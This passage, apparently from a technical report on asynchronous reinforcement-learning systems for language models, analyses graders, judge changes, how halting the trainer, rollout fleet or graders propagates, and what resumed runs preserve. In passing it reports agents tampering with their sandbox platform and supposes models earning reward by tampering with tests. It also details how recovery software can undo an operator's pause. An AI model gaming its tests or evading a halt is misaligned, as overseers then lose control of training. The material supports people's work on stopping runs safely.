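A test suite is easy to restart, but it needs the files that the agent left behind. DSec runs the tests in the agent's own sandbox after the agent's last command, so an operator can't delete the sandbox until grading is done. The tests also create caches and temporary files in the sandbox. DeltaBox can take a snapshot before the tests and restore it afterward, which keeps those files out of any later work.

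### How one missing grade holds back a group

A missing grade delays a GRPO group just as an unfinished attempt does. Suppose seven of eight attempts have failed, with a reward of 0, and the eighth is still waiting for the judge. If it also fails, the group provides no learning signal. If it succeeds and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. Dropping the ungraded attempt would leave only the seven failures, and so no learning signal, even if the dropped attempt was correct.

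A few missing grades can delay many attempts. Gao and colleagues trained with batches of 512 attempts in groups of eight. If 1% of the grades were late, at random, the chance that a group had at least one late grade would be

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

About five of the 64 groups would have to wait, which means that five late grades would hold back about 40 attempts.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes an early rollout design that started a new task only when a whole group of attempts had finished, so one slow attempt could keep new work from starting. The current design starts a new task whenever enough attempts have finished to make up a group, even if they came from different groups. This keeps the GPUs busy, but an incomplete group must still wait for its last grade.

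RollArt can start more attempts than the trainer needs and stop those still running once it has enough. Generation was 1.62 times as fast with 36 groups of 12 attempts as with 32 groups of 8. The spare attempts can replace those that fail or get stuck. But this can favor short attempts, because the system keeps those that finish first. Regenerating only the unfinished attempts can favor short ones for the same reason.

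### Where grading runs

Reserving GPUs for a grader is often wasteful because attempts finish in bursts and the GPUs sit idle in between. In a coding run on 32 GPUs, Gao and colleagues reserved four for a reward model with 7 billion parameters, which used an average of 7.4% of those four GPUs' capacity. Running the grader on the same GPUs as the policy would avoid the idle time, but the two models would then compete for memory.

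RollArt instead sends attempts to a serverless platform, which starts copies of the grader when there is work and removes them afterward. Gao and colleagues tested it with three simultaneous mathematics runs. Average use of the grading GPUs rose from 6% to 88%, and the rollout time per step fell from 158 to 77 seconds. Much of that speedup probably came from using the GPUs that grading no longer needed, which doubled the rollout GPUs from four to eight. Sending an attempt to the platform took 0.01 seconds on average and at most 2.1 seconds.

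DSec has a service that runs short checks, such as compiling a program or testing its output, in containers that are already open, and cleans up after each check. It can also give a check exclusive use of a GPU, or part of one, when the score depends on speed.

Stopping one run is harder when it shares a grader with others. If three runs use the same grading platform, shutting down one run's GPUs leaves the grader working for the other two, and it may still be processing attempts from the stopped run. Shutting down the grader would stop grading for all three, so to stop it for only one, the platform must label each request with the run that sent it. The platform must also keep old versions of the grader available, or an update intended for one run could change the scores in the others.

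### Changing the judge during a pause

A pause is a convenient time to fix a judge's prompt or replace its model, but even a small change can affect what the policy learns. Partly graded groups face the greatest immediate risk.

Suppose eight attempts at a task are equally good. The old judge gives each of the first four a score of 0.7. During the pause, someone installs a stricter judge, which gives each of the other four 0.5. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the first four have an advantage of 1 and the other four have an advantage of −1. The trainer will make the first four more likely and the other four less likely, although their scores differ only because the judge changed.

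GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each attempt's score, so a new grader's strictness matters only if the old grader scored part of the group. A system should therefore store the grader's version with every score and use one version for each whole group. If the grader changes when a group is partly scored, the system can either regrade the scored attempts with the new grader or finish the group with the old one.

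Scoring each group with a single judge version doesn't help if the new judge ranks attempts differently. Suppose the old judge gives a correct but untidy program 0.9 and a neat but faulty one 0.3, while a new rubric gives them 0.5 and 0.7. In a group of two, the advantages switch from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1. The run is now training the model to prefer neatness over correctness, even though the policy, tasks and optimizer haven't changed.

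A change to one number can have a similar effect. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a reward that includes a penalty for long reasoning. For an attempt with *ℓ* reasoning tokens, the penalty is

min{*C*, *k* × *ℓ*/*L*}

where *L* is a reference length, *C* is the largest possible penalty, and *k* is smaller when the instructions ask the model to think harder. DeepSeek compares only attempts with the same requested effort, and calculates their advantages by subtracting the mean reward.

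Suppose *k* is 0.5 and *L* is 100,000, and two correct attempts use 10,000 and 30,000 tokens. Their rewards are 0.95 and 0.85, so their advantages are 0.05 and −0.05, and training favors the shorter one. If the run resumed with *k* set to zero, both advantages would be zero. Doubling *k* would double the pressure toward short reasoning. A resumed run therefore needs the right values for these constants, which take up almost no storage.

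Scores can also change even when nobody has edited the grader. Some tasks have time limits, such as games that give an agent a fixed time for each move. In a test of DSec with a chess program, other work using half of the machine's capacity made each step take 45.2% longer. DeepSeek's scheduling controls reduced the slowdown to 17.3%. If a run resumes on slower or busier machines, the same policy may run out of time more often and earn lower rewards.

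In distillation, changing a teacher directly affects what the student learns. If one teacher gives a token a probability of 90% and its replacement gives it 10%, the student may have to unlearn what it has just learned. DeepSeek used more than 40 teachers in the final stage of training V4.1-Flash and sometimes changed the active teachers, the mix of tasks, or the limits on concurrent work during the run. Rollouts from before and after a change could be in progress together, so the system had to manage the transition. A checkpoint should therefore record which teachers were active and which configuration each unfinished rollout belongs to.

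## Whether halting one part halts the whole

Each fleet needs its own stop command, but the fleets also depend on one another, so stopping one can eventually bring the others to a halt. The argument goes as follows:

1. Only an update by the trainer creates a new policy version.
2. The trainer can't compute an update without a batch of graded rollouts that are within the age limit.
3. Those rollouts need a rollout fleet to generate them, graders to score them and, for agent tasks, environments to act in.

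If all of this holds, halting the trainer stops learning at once. Halting any other part stops it only after the trainer has used up the rollouts in the buffer. How long that takes depends mainly on the buffer's size and the age limit on rollouts.

### How many updates are left without new rollouts

The guide to asynchronous training from NVIDIA has an example configuration with 32 prompts per step, four attempts at each prompt and a maximum age of one step. The library calculates the size of the rollout buffer as

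buffer size = prompts per step × maximum age × 2

which gives 32 × 1 × 2 = 64 groups, or 256 rollouts. Suppose the buffer is full when the trainer is about to start step 10, and an operator terminates the rollout fleet:

1. At step 10, the trainer uses the 32 groups meant for that step and produces version 11.
2. At step 11, it uses the other 32 groups, which version 10 generated, and produces version 12.
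3. At step 12, the buffer is empty. Rollouts for this step would have to come from version 11 or 12, and no engine has run either of them. The trainer waits.

Once the rollout fleet stops, this trainer can make at most two more updates, and it may make only one. According to NVIDIA's reference page for the buffer, *nemo_rl.algorithms.async_utils.replay_buffer*, the trainer stalls until the current step has a full batch. If the fleet stopped when 31 of the 32 groups for step 11 had finished, training would end with version 11, and those 31 groups would stay in the buffer.

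The median step in the Miles run took 263 seconds, so two updates at that pace take less than nine minutes. They could go faster, because a trainer with a full buffer doesn't have to wait for generation.

A higher age limit allows the trainer to make more updates after losing its rollout fleet. With a maximum age of 4, version 10 can generate rollouts for steps 11 to 14, so a trainer that lost its fleet at the start of step 10 could make up to five updates. In general, an age limit of *N* allows up to *N* + 1 updates. For a maximum age of 4, NVIDIA's formula gives a buffer of 256 groups, enough for eight steps, but the age limit prevents the fleet from filling it with usable rollouts. NVIDIA's *Train with Single-Controller (Async GRPO and PPO)* describes a newer, experimental training loop whose standard setup makes the buffer just large enough for *N* + 1 steps.

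### How far the fleet runs on without a trainer

Suppose instead that the operator stops the trainer during step 10, after it has taken its batch from the buffer. The fleet is running version 10, and with a maximum age of 1 it can generate rollouts only for step 11. In NVIDIA's library, a program called the collector sends out the prompts. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.async_utils.trajectory_collector*, once the collector has sent the prompts for every step that version 10 can serve, generation stops until the next weight update. The fleet therefore completes at most 32 groups, or 128 rollouts, after the trainer stops, including some already in progress.

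AReaL gets a similar result by capping the number of unfinished and waiting rollouts. Li and colleagues list it among the systems that set this cap at (*η* + 1) × batch size, where *η* is the maximum staleness. With the 128-rollout batches in NVIDIA's example and a maximum staleness of 1, the cap would be 256, the same as the size of NVIDIA's buffer. When the trainer stops, rollouts no longer leave the buffer, and generation halts once the total reaches the cap.

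In both libraries, halting the fleet eventually halts training. Halting the trainer also eventually halts generation, because the libraries limit staleness. Li and colleagues list four systems without such a limit, including Laminar and LlamaRL. NVIDIA's newer training loop also has a "windowed" mode, in which the fleet keeps generating until the buffer is full. The user sets the buffer's size, so it could hold hours of work.

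The engines in a fleet that has gone idle this way still hold version 10 in memory, and they will start generating again as soon as a new version arrives.

### The effect of halting each part

The table applies the argument to a run with separate fleets and NVIDIA's example settings.

| Part halted | When learning halts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | at once | generation of up to 128 more rollouts |
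| Rollout fleet | after at most two updates | grading of finished rollouts; commands in sandboxes |
| Graders | after at most two updates | generation, until it reaches its limit |
| Environments | after at most two updates, if every batch includes agent tasks | rollouts on text-only tasks |
| Controller | after the current update, at the latest | requests that engines have already accepted; commands in sandboxes |
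| Weight transfer | after at most two updates | generation with the old policy version, until it reaches its limit |

Some runs don't have all of these parts. A run that trains only on mathematics problems needs no sandboxes, so it has no environments to halt. Its grader may be a few lines of code inside another program, so an operator couldn't shut it down separately.

In a run that mixes agent tasks with text-only ones, the effect of halting the environments depends on how the system forms batches. If 10% of prompts are agent tasks, the chance that a random batch of 32 prompts contains none of them is 0.9³², or about 3.4%, so a system that waits for every group will almost certainly stall within a batch or two. But NVIDIA's library can also drop failed prompts and replace them with later ones, up to a set limit, which is zero in the example configuration. With a higher limit, training might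 continue on the text-only tasks alone after the sandboxes are shut down.

Halting the controller affects the other parts of the run because they wait for its instructions. In NVIDIA's newer loop, a single program directs both generation and training. If either one crashes, the error reaches the program that launched the run, and rollouts in progress finish before the controller exits.

Cutting off weight transfer can halt a run sooner than the table suggests. If a transfer hangs in NVIDIA's newer loop, the trainer waits and the engines stay paused for the new weights, so learning and generation both stop. The frozen requests can time out during the hang, which NVIDIA warns can last indefinitely if the user has set no time limit for the transfer. If the user has moved the transfer into a separate program and that program dies, the whole run ends.

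Less work continues after a halt in the synchronous layout than in an asynchronous one. The system handles one batch at a time, so when generation halts, the trainer makes one more update if the batch is complete and none otherwise. When generation and training share the same GPUs, an operator who terminates the trainer's machines also terminates the rollout engines. NVIDIA's newer loop can reproduce the one-batch behavior with separate fleets if the user configures generation to run zero batches ahead.

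### Experiments that killed the trainer

The best direct evidence comes from experiments in which Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) deliberately and repeatedly broke the trainer in the middle of a run while the rollout fleet was working. They report the experiments in *RobustRL*, the conference version of their earlier paper.

In a 2025 preprint, Chen and colleagues describe experiments on a cluster of 256 Nvidia H20 GPUs, of which the full training runs used 128. The asynchronous runs divided the GPUs equally between the trainer and the rollout fleet. The team trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and the larger model also on software repair, for 100 steps of 512 rollouts each. Once in every ten steps, at a random moment, they caused a trainer failure by killing all the trainers.

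ByteRobust, a recovery system designed for pretraining, restarts the entire run after any failure. RobustRL restarts only the trainer. In an asynchronous run, the engines keep generating rollouts and the agents keep working in their sandboxes while the trainer restarts. When the trainer comes back, it loads the latest checkpoint and collects the finished rollouts.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, a restart took the following times:

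| GPUs | ByteRobust | RobustRL |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 255.8 s | 172.3 s |
| 128 | 314.0 s | 177.0 s |
| 256 | 402.7 s | 227.0 s |

With ten failures per run, RobustRL saved 0.8 to 2.1 hours on mathematics with the smaller model, 1.4 to 1.6 hours with the larger one, and 3.5 to 4.5 hours on software repair. The faster restart explains only part of this. On 128 GPUs, it saves 137 seconds per failure with the smaller model, or about 23 minutes over ten failures. Most of the remaining savings probably come from not generating rollouts again. That would also explain why software repair gained the most, since its rollouts took the longest, with the slowest 1% running for more than 1,050 seconds.

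Synchronous runs benefited too, although their GPUs can't generate rollouts while the trainer is down. After a failure during the training phase, RobustRL retrieved the finished batch and repeated only the update, whereas ByteRobust had to generate the whole batch again.

These results support the first half of the argument. Each time the trainer failed, learning stopped for about three or four minutes, plus the time to detect the failure. In an asynchronous run, generation could continue. The results are less informative about long halts, because RobustRL always restored the trainer within minutes, probably before the rollout fleet ran out of work.

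The failures were also far more frequent than in practice. Chen and colleagues cite training at Meta in which 100,000 GPUs had an error every 18 minutes, equivalent to one every 117 hours on 256 GPUs. Their own shortest runs had roughly one an hour. RobustRL's advantage shrank as failures became less frequent. In a test on 64 GPUs, it finished 50 steps 12.2% sooner than ByteRobust at the highest failure rate and 2.2% sooner at the lowest. With no failures, the two took about the same time. The comparison favored ByteRobust in one respect, because it excluded the time ByteRobust would normally need to find replacement machines.

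### What "effective training time" measures

The main result in *RobustRL* is its effective training time ratio, the share of a run's time spent on useful work. With the smaller model on mathematics, the ratio was over 80% for RobustRL and 60% for ByteRobust. At one point in a run, ByteRobust's ratio fell to 20% because both the trainer and the rollout fleet were restarting.

This ratio counts generation as useful work even when no learning is taking place. While the trainer is down and the fleet is running, each minute counts as

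rollout machines / (rollout machines + trainer machines)

of a minute. With equal fleets, that is one half. Suppose the trainer is down for 12 minutes in an hour that otherwise goes perfectly. The ratio is

(48 + 12 × 0.5) / 60 = 90%

although the trainer was working for only 80% of the hour. In Reflection's run, where the rollout fleet was 3.9 to 5.4 times the size of the trainer, an hour with no trainer at all would score between 80% and 84%, as long as the fleet had prompts to work on. The ratio is a reasonable measure of how well a system uses its hardware, but an outside observer couldn't use it to tell whether learning had halted.

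ByteRobust's score is inflated because the ratio counts both attempts as useful when the system discards rollouts and generates them again. The true difference between the two systems may therefore be larger than 20 points.

### Isolation in one direction

Losing part of the rollout fleet has much less effect than losing the trainer. When Chen and colleagues broke rollout machines every five steps, generation continued at its usual speed because other engines took over their work. A replacement engine for the larger model takes about 119 seconds to start: up to 60 to find a machine and open a container, 49 to start the inference program and 10 to fetch the weights.

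Laminar, by Sheng and colleagues, takes this separation further by placing relay programs between the trainer and the engines. The trainer gives each new policy version to the relays and continues training, and each engine fetches the new weights when it is ready. No engine has to wait for another, and the trainer doesn't have to wait for any particular rollout. According to Sheng and colleagues, the failure of one rollout machine therefore doesn't halt the run. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, Laminar trained up to 5.48 times as fast as earlier systems, so this further separation doesn't seem to slow training.

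Laminar has no fixed limit on staleness, so a trainer failure wouldn't automatically make the engines run out of permitted work. They could continue with the last model version they received for as long as they had prompts and somewhere to store the results.

Fewer systems protect the trainer. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier systems with fault-tolerant rollout fleets still restart everything when the trainer fails. They also expect the trainer to fail more often than the rollout fleet, because the trainer's machines communicate in more complicated ways. They cite about 30 interruptions a week per thousand GPUs in pretraining, compared with 2.2 in ordinary inference.

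Some failures interrupt the whole run even in RobustRL. Its management programs assign tasks, store the conversations and connect the model to its tools. They run on separate machines without GPUs, and most have only one copy. If one fails, RobustRL restarts the entire run, even if the trainer and rollout engines are working normally. Shutting down one of these small programs would therefore interrupt more of the run than shutting down the trainer, but only temporarily, because the system would restart everything automatically.

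Both designs also let weights spread without the trainer. In RobustRL, an engine that has the newest version can pass it to others, and a replacement engine can get its weights this way at any time. Disconnecting the trainer prevents newer versions from reaching the fleet, but engines with older weights can still update to the last version the trainer sent out.

### When software rebuilds the trainer

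In the first premise, "the trainer" means a role in the run, not the particular machines that perform it. If an operator terminates those machines, recovery software may assign the role to other machines.

RobustRL can take the replacements from the rollout fleet:

1. The software detects that a trainer machine has failed.
2. It ends one rollout engine and assigns that engine's machine to the trainer.
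3. All the trainer's programs restart and load the latest checkpoint.
4. The rollout fleet requests a new machine for itself and continues with one engine fewer until it arrives.

Borrowing a rollout machine takes seconds, compared with minutes to wait for a new machine. The two fleets must be in the same data center, and the borrowed machine must have the same hardware as the one it replaces. Borrowing can't help a synchronous run, which has no separate rollout machines.

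Chen and colleagues describe replacing failed machines but don't report building a complete trainer from the rollout fleet. Still, there is no obvious reason it couldn't be done. Alibaba's system already moves machines from generation to training within seconds, and in a run like Reflection's, the rollout fleet has several times as many GPUs as the trainer. To prevent a rebuild, an operator would have to disable the recovery software or block access to the checkpoints.

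Recovery software could also undo a pause. RobustRL treats the trainer as failed and restarts its programs if its GPUs show no tensor-core activity (the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of training) for five minutes during the training phase. A trainer that an operator had paused during an update would also show no such activity, so learning would probably resume within about ten minutes unless someone had turned off the check.

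Rollout engines are less likely to be restarted by mistake. If an engine produces no text for 60 seconds, RobustRL sends it a test message and replaces it only if it doesn't reply. A paused engine that still answers messages would therefore not be replaced.

vLLM's *容灾* ("Fault tolerance") describes vime, a reinforcement-learning framework that restarts rollout engines when they stop responding to health checks. Vime leaves trainer failures to the cluster's scheduler and the checkpoint system. If an operator killed every rollout engine, vime might restart them automatically, but whether a killed trainer restarted would depend on how the cluster was configured.

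Repeatedly killing the trainer does not end the run. RobustRL treats a second failure in the same step as a code fault and restarts the whole run. It does the same if the first step after a restart fails, or if the trainer twice fails to start.

The version number and GPU activity can be misleading signs of whether learning has halted. When NVIDIA's newer loop runs short of data, it can skip a step but still increase the version number, even though the weights haven't changed. The trainer can also be busy while the policy stays the same, since in runs with a critic, NVIDIA's library can train the critic alone for a set number of steps before it first changes the policy. Comparing the weights themselves, for instance by computing a checksum of each version, would be more reliable.

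### Learning from stored rollouts

The second premise depends partly on the age limit, which is configurable. NVIDIA's newer loop has a "ready-first" mode that limits how far ahead the fleet can generate but never discards a rollout for being too old. Removing the age limit lets the trainer use rollouts it would otherwise discard, but it doesn't refill the buffer. With 64 groups in the buffer and 32 in each batch, a trainer without a rollout fleet would still run out after two steps.

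A trainer that reuses rollouts could keep running for longer after the rollout fleet stops. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a critic, often reuses rollouts on a small scale. In NVIDIA's library, one PPO step can make several updates from the same batch, so the last two steps could change the weights more than twice.

The trainer could reuse far more if the run has kept an archive of its rollouts. NVIDIA's newer loop can save every rollout that the trainer uses, with its tokens, reward, final advantage and original probabilities, which is nearly everything a GRPO update needs. NVIDIA intends this option for debugging and recommends leaving it off in production. vime has a similar option, which lets engineers rerun the training side without generating new rollouts.

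With a large enough archive of rollouts, a trainer could keep producing new policy versions after every rollout engine had shut down. The updates would become less reliable as the rollouts aged, at a rate that depends on the training method. An archive would probably support only a limited number of useful updates, and it would contain no record of how the newest version behaves.

Stored rollouts can also train a different model. Developers commonly fine-tune one model on another's successful answers, which requires only the text and a way to choose the good attempts. If only the trainer halts, the rollout fleet's policy stays the same, but its rollouts could still improve a model in another run.

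The third premise assumes the run generates its own rollouts. If some come from a live product, shutting down the run's rollout fleet won't stop those from arriving.

### The current model keeps acting

A rollout in progress doesn't need the trainer, because the engine already has the weights and the agent can keep running commands in its sandbox. If the trainer in the Miles run had stopped, up to 128 rollouts could have continued, each for as long as an hour. The fleet can also start attempts at new tasks after the trainer stops, until it reaches its limit.

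Whether stopping the trainer also stops the rollouts matters most when someone wants to stop a run because of the model's behavior. When DeepSeek's agents tampered with their sandbox platform, stopping the trainer would have kept training from reinforcing that behavior, but the agents would have continued running on the current policy version, with the same tendencies.

If an operator stops only the rollout fleet, the model chooses no further actions, but the trainer can still learn from the rollouts in the buffer. If the model earned high rewards in those rollouts by tampering with its tests, one or two more updates could strengthen the habit. To prevent both further actions and further learning, the operator has to stop the rollout fleet and the trainer together, along with the sandboxes, where earlier commands may still be running.

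## When a resumed run is the same run

Suppose an operator stops every part of a run together, saves its state and restarts it later. Most engineers would call the restarted run a continuation of the old one, but that can mean three different things:

- Identical numbers: every weight ends up exactly as it would have without the stop, down to the last bit.
- The same statistical distribution of updates: the model may answer some tasks differently than it would have, but no kind of answer, and so no kind of update, has become more or less likely.
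- Similar final performance: test scores fall within the range that the same training recipe produces when engineers repeat it with different random seeds.

A run that meets a stricter standard should also meet the looser ones. The reverse doesn't hold, because a run can reach a normal final score after training on several skewed batches.

The table shows what an asynchronous run on agent tasks would need to meet each standard. Each row adds requirements to those in the row above. The ratings are estimates and assume that nothing outside the run has changed.

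| What survives the stop | Identical numbers | Same distribution of updates | Similar final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | no | no | possible |
| Full trainer checkpoint, including the position in the data | no | after the first few batches | likely |
| Also the rollout buffer | no | after the first few batches | likely |
| Also unfinished rollouts and their sandboxes | no | yes | likely |
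| Also random seeds, the order of events, deterministic software and the same hardware | yes | yes | yes |

A synchronous run that stops between updates needs much less saved state because it has no unfinished or unused rollouts. With deterministic software, a trainer checkpoint that includes the random-number states can be enough to reproduce exactly the numbers the run would have produced without stopping.

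### Why identical numbers are hard to get

Computers do most of a model's arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives the same result. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. The order of addition therefore affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders produced 102 different sums.

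GPUs usually add numbers in the same order each time they repeat a calculation. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, every result was the same. But an inference engine processes requests in batches, and the batch size partly determines how the additions are split up. A request's result can therefore depend on how busy the engine is.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by giving a 30-billion-parameter model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. The model always chose its most likely next token, so there was no deliberate randomness, but its wording still changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33.

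Pausing a rollout can also change the order of addition. When an engine rebuilds a KV cache from saved tokens, it processes them together, although it originally generated many of them one at a time. This groups the additions differently, so the rollout may continue differently than if its cache had survived, even under the same weights. The differences are probably too small to favor any particular kind of answer, so they should hardly affect the distribution of updates, although they can keep a resumed run from reproducing exactly the same numbers.

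The trainer has a similar problem. In some gradient calculations, parallel processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

In asynchronous training, the order in which rollouts arrive can also vary between runs. If a batch has room for one more group and two groups finish a millisecond apart, a tiny delay can decide which one the trainer uses. That choice changes the next policy version and every rollout it generates. If engines change weights in the middle of a rollout, the token at which they switch also depends on timing.

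Apple's training system fixes part of this. In *RLAX*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a controller that saves its position in the prompt mix and the state of its random-number generators, usually once per training step, so it sends out exactly the same prompts after a restart. They say the rollouts will also follow the same path as in an uninterrupted run, but their usual settings let the trainer use rollouts up to 32 versions old, so which ones it uses probably still depends on timing.

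To repeat an asynchronous run exactly, a system would have to record which groups entered each batch and when each engine changed weights, then enforce the same order. This is possible for work the run has already done, but after a clean pause there is no record to follow, because the uninterrupted run never took place. Two uninterrupted asynchronous runs wouldn't match each other either, so it is reasonable to expect identical numbers from a synchronous run or a replay, but odd to expect them from an asynchronous run after it resumes.

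### What deterministic systems achieve and what they cost

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by using batch-invariant versions of kernels, the small GPU programs that each perform one operation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two independent reinforcement-learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical curves. The trainer also needed deterministic settings, including an older version of its attention kernel. Deterministic generation was 34% slower on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's earlier version. At the time, LMSYS supported only models without separate experts.

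Throughput can fall much further when an engine mixes deterministic and ordinary requests. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), the engine ran 11 requests together, and only one needed a deterministic result. The engine had to use the slower kernels for all 11, and total throughput fell by 56%.

Newer systems have reduced the overhead of determinism. *DeepSeek-V4* describes batch-invariant, deterministic kernels for both training and inference, in models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. One difficulty was that engines normally spread a long text across several processors when the GPU has spare capacity, which changes the order of addition. DeepSeek wrote two attention kernels, one for a single processor and one for several, that add the numbers in the same order. It calls the total overhead minimal but gives no figure.

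Xin and colleagues took a different approach with Detent. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but outputs can vary because the engine switches between kernels as its load changes. Detent fixes the values that determine the choice of kernel before the engine starts. In ordinary serving, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard engine, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes.

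Xin and colleagues generated 512 reinforcement-learning rollouts with fixed seeds on each of three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Every rollout stayed identical when they changed the other requests in the batch or which part of the text was already cached. A rollout that Detent rebuilds from a token log should therefore continue exactly as it would have without the stop, provided the weights are the same. In their tests, throughput was 8% to 16% lower than normal.

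These guarantees apply only to one model on one hardware layout, with the same engine version and settings. A run that resumes on more or fewer GPUs may split each layer differently, which changes the order of addition again. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents kernels that give identical results across such splits. Xin and colleagues haven't yet tested their system on agent tasks. No public report shows an operator stopping a large asynchronous agent run and resuming it with identical numbers.

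Developers have another reason to make the trainer's numbers match the engine's. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that small numerical differences between the two can destabilize training by themselves. In Xin and colleagues' test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ordinary run's average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, while the run with matching numbers stayed stable and reached 0.843. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a similar match in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Developers who adopt deterministic software to keep training stable will also find it easier to resume a run exactly.

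### Why a clean pause adds no staleness

The other two standards don't require identical numbers, and a run can still meet them after a long pause. Neither Adam's update nor the importance-sampling ratio depends on wall-clock time. If their inputs stay the same during a pause, the next update has the same distribution whether the pause lasts one second or six months.

Staleness is measured in policy versions, not hours, so it doesn't grow during a pause. One run at Apple accepted rollouts up to 32 versions old. Each update took about 45 seconds, so 32 versions normally took about 24 minutes. If the limit had been 24 minutes instead of 32 versions, a half-hour pause would have made every rollout in the buffer too old.

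The argument holds only if the trainer and the rollout fleet stop at compatible versions and the learning-rate schedule counts training steps or active time. A schedule that follows wall-clock time would keep lowering the learning rate while the machines were off. The trainer and the rollout fleet must also run at similar relative speeds before and after the stop. With half as many rollout engines, for instance, each rollout might span more or fewer updates than before, which would change the typical staleness.

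*When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (Mitra, 2026) tested the argument about the optimizer by simulating interruptions like those of satellites that lose solar power in the Earth's shadow. A small GPT-2-style language model resumed from its full saved state reached exactly the same result as one trained without gaps. An image classifier reached 87.3% accuracy, versus 88.1% without gaps. Mitra attributes the difference to the images arriving in a different order after each restart, which is a good reason to save the position in the data.

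Losing the optimizer state did cause harm. When gaps were short and frequent and the language model lost the state at each one, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose from 24.9 to 25.6. The experiment used small supervised models on a single GPU, so it didn't test rollouts, graders or sandboxes.

### What ages by the calendar

Even when a run restores all its own state, things outside it may have changed. Suppose a task asks for the newest version of a software library, and the stored answer is 3.1. During a six-month pause, the library's developers release 3.2. A model that searches correctly will now answer 3.2 and receive no reward.

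A new sandbox that installs the latest version of each library from a package server may behave differently from the one it replaces, without producing an error. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments. In one mode, version 1.3 left the first reward out of the recorded total for most episodes. A program designed for version 0.29 logged no episodes with version 1.3. Training continued in both cases.

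Passwords and access tokens can expire during a pause. A provider can also update or withdraw a hosted judge model, which affects scoring as any change of grader does. Storing the judge's weights with the run avoids this problem. After a long pause, another job may be using the original GPUs, and the operator may need to install security updates. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or a different version of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, can change numerical results.

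The effects of a pause therefore depend on its length and on what the run uses. These are rough estimates for an agent run with web access:

| | One hour | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, optimizer and staleness | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Sandboxes | some may time out | lost unless someone saved them or extended their limits | saved copies may need old software to run |
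| Credentials | short-lived ones expire | many need renewing | most need renewing |
| Web pages and packages | almost unchanged | some changes | many changes |
| Hosted judge | almost certainly the same | probably the same | may have changed or disappeared |
| Software and hardware | the same | probably the same | probably different |

Some of these changes also happen during an uninterrupted run. Reflection's campaign lasted about four weeks, so the web would have changed no more during a one-week pause than it did during the campaign, but far more during a six-month pause.

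Operators can prevent much of this ageing by storing copies of the packages, web pages and software that a run uses. A mathematics run with a fixed grader and stored software needs almost nothing from outside, so a six-month pause should affect it little more than an hour's pause would. But a run that learns from live websites can't return to the same distribution of tasks, however carefully the operator saves its state.

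Keeping the optimizer state still seems best if the tasks have changed. Mitra deliberately altered the image classifier's data after each gap, and restoring everything still worked at least as well as the alternatives.

### The cost of keeping only the trainer checkpoint

Saving everything takes preparation, so it helps to know what a run loses if only the trainer checkpoint survives. For example, a run might use batches of 512 rollouts, with each rollout taking 20 minutes. The rollout fleet has 1,024 rollouts in progress, on average half finished, and one full batch is waiting in the buffer.

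The unfinished rollouts represent 1,024 × 10 minutes of work, and the buffer represents 512 × 20 minutes. Together that is 20,480 rollout-minutes, or about 341 rollout-hours. Since the fleet works on 1,024 rollouts at once, it can replace them all in 20 minutes. In general, the lost fleet time is

*D* × (1/2 + *B*/*C*)

where *D* is the duration of a rollout, *B* is the number in the buffer and *C* is the number in progress. The loss is greater if durations vary, because a stop is more likely to catch long rollouts than short ones. With an exponential distribution and the same 20-minute average, it would be 30 minutes. With rollouts as long as those in Alibaba's repository-building tasks, which averaged 1.93 hours, it would be at least that long.

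This assumes that the operator saved a checkpoint just before stopping. The fleet in the example needs ten minutes to generate each batch, so redoing each update since the last checkpoint takes another ten minutes. If the trainer saves every 50 steps, a crash just before the next save loses more than eight hours, and an average crash loses about four. The age of the checkpoint can therefore matter much more than losing the rollouts.

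Regenerating all the rollouts wastes 20 minutes of compute but avoids the bias toward short answers that comes from replacing only the unfinished ones.

A single stop affects only a few updates. In the example, the buffer and the rollouts in progress add up to three batches. A four-week run with an update every ten minutes makes about 4,000 updates, so even if all three batches were biased, they would affect less than 0.1% of them. But if a busy cluster interrupted the run every two hours, three of every 12 batches could be biased. A method that is harmless for one planned stop may therefore be unsuitable for a cluster that preempts jobs often.

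### Comparisons of interrupted and uninterrupted runs

Direct measurements are scarce. Zhou and colleagues interrupted a run of Apple's system once and saw no observable deviation in its reward curve. Their main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter model and lasted less than 13 hours. Chen and colleagues repeatedly killed the trainer in 100-step runs with models of up to 32 billion parameters. *APRIL* interrupted rollouts at every step without serious harm, in experiments with models of at most 8 billion parameters.

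*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes an ordinary recovery in unusual detail. A planned 50-update run restarted from checkpoint 35 and repeated updates 36 to 40, so it computed 55 updates to keep 50. The restart restored the optimizer and random-number states, but the paper does not claim that the result matches an uninterrupted run bit for bit. No published comparison of resumed and uninterrupted runs covers a frontier-scale run or a pause of several months.

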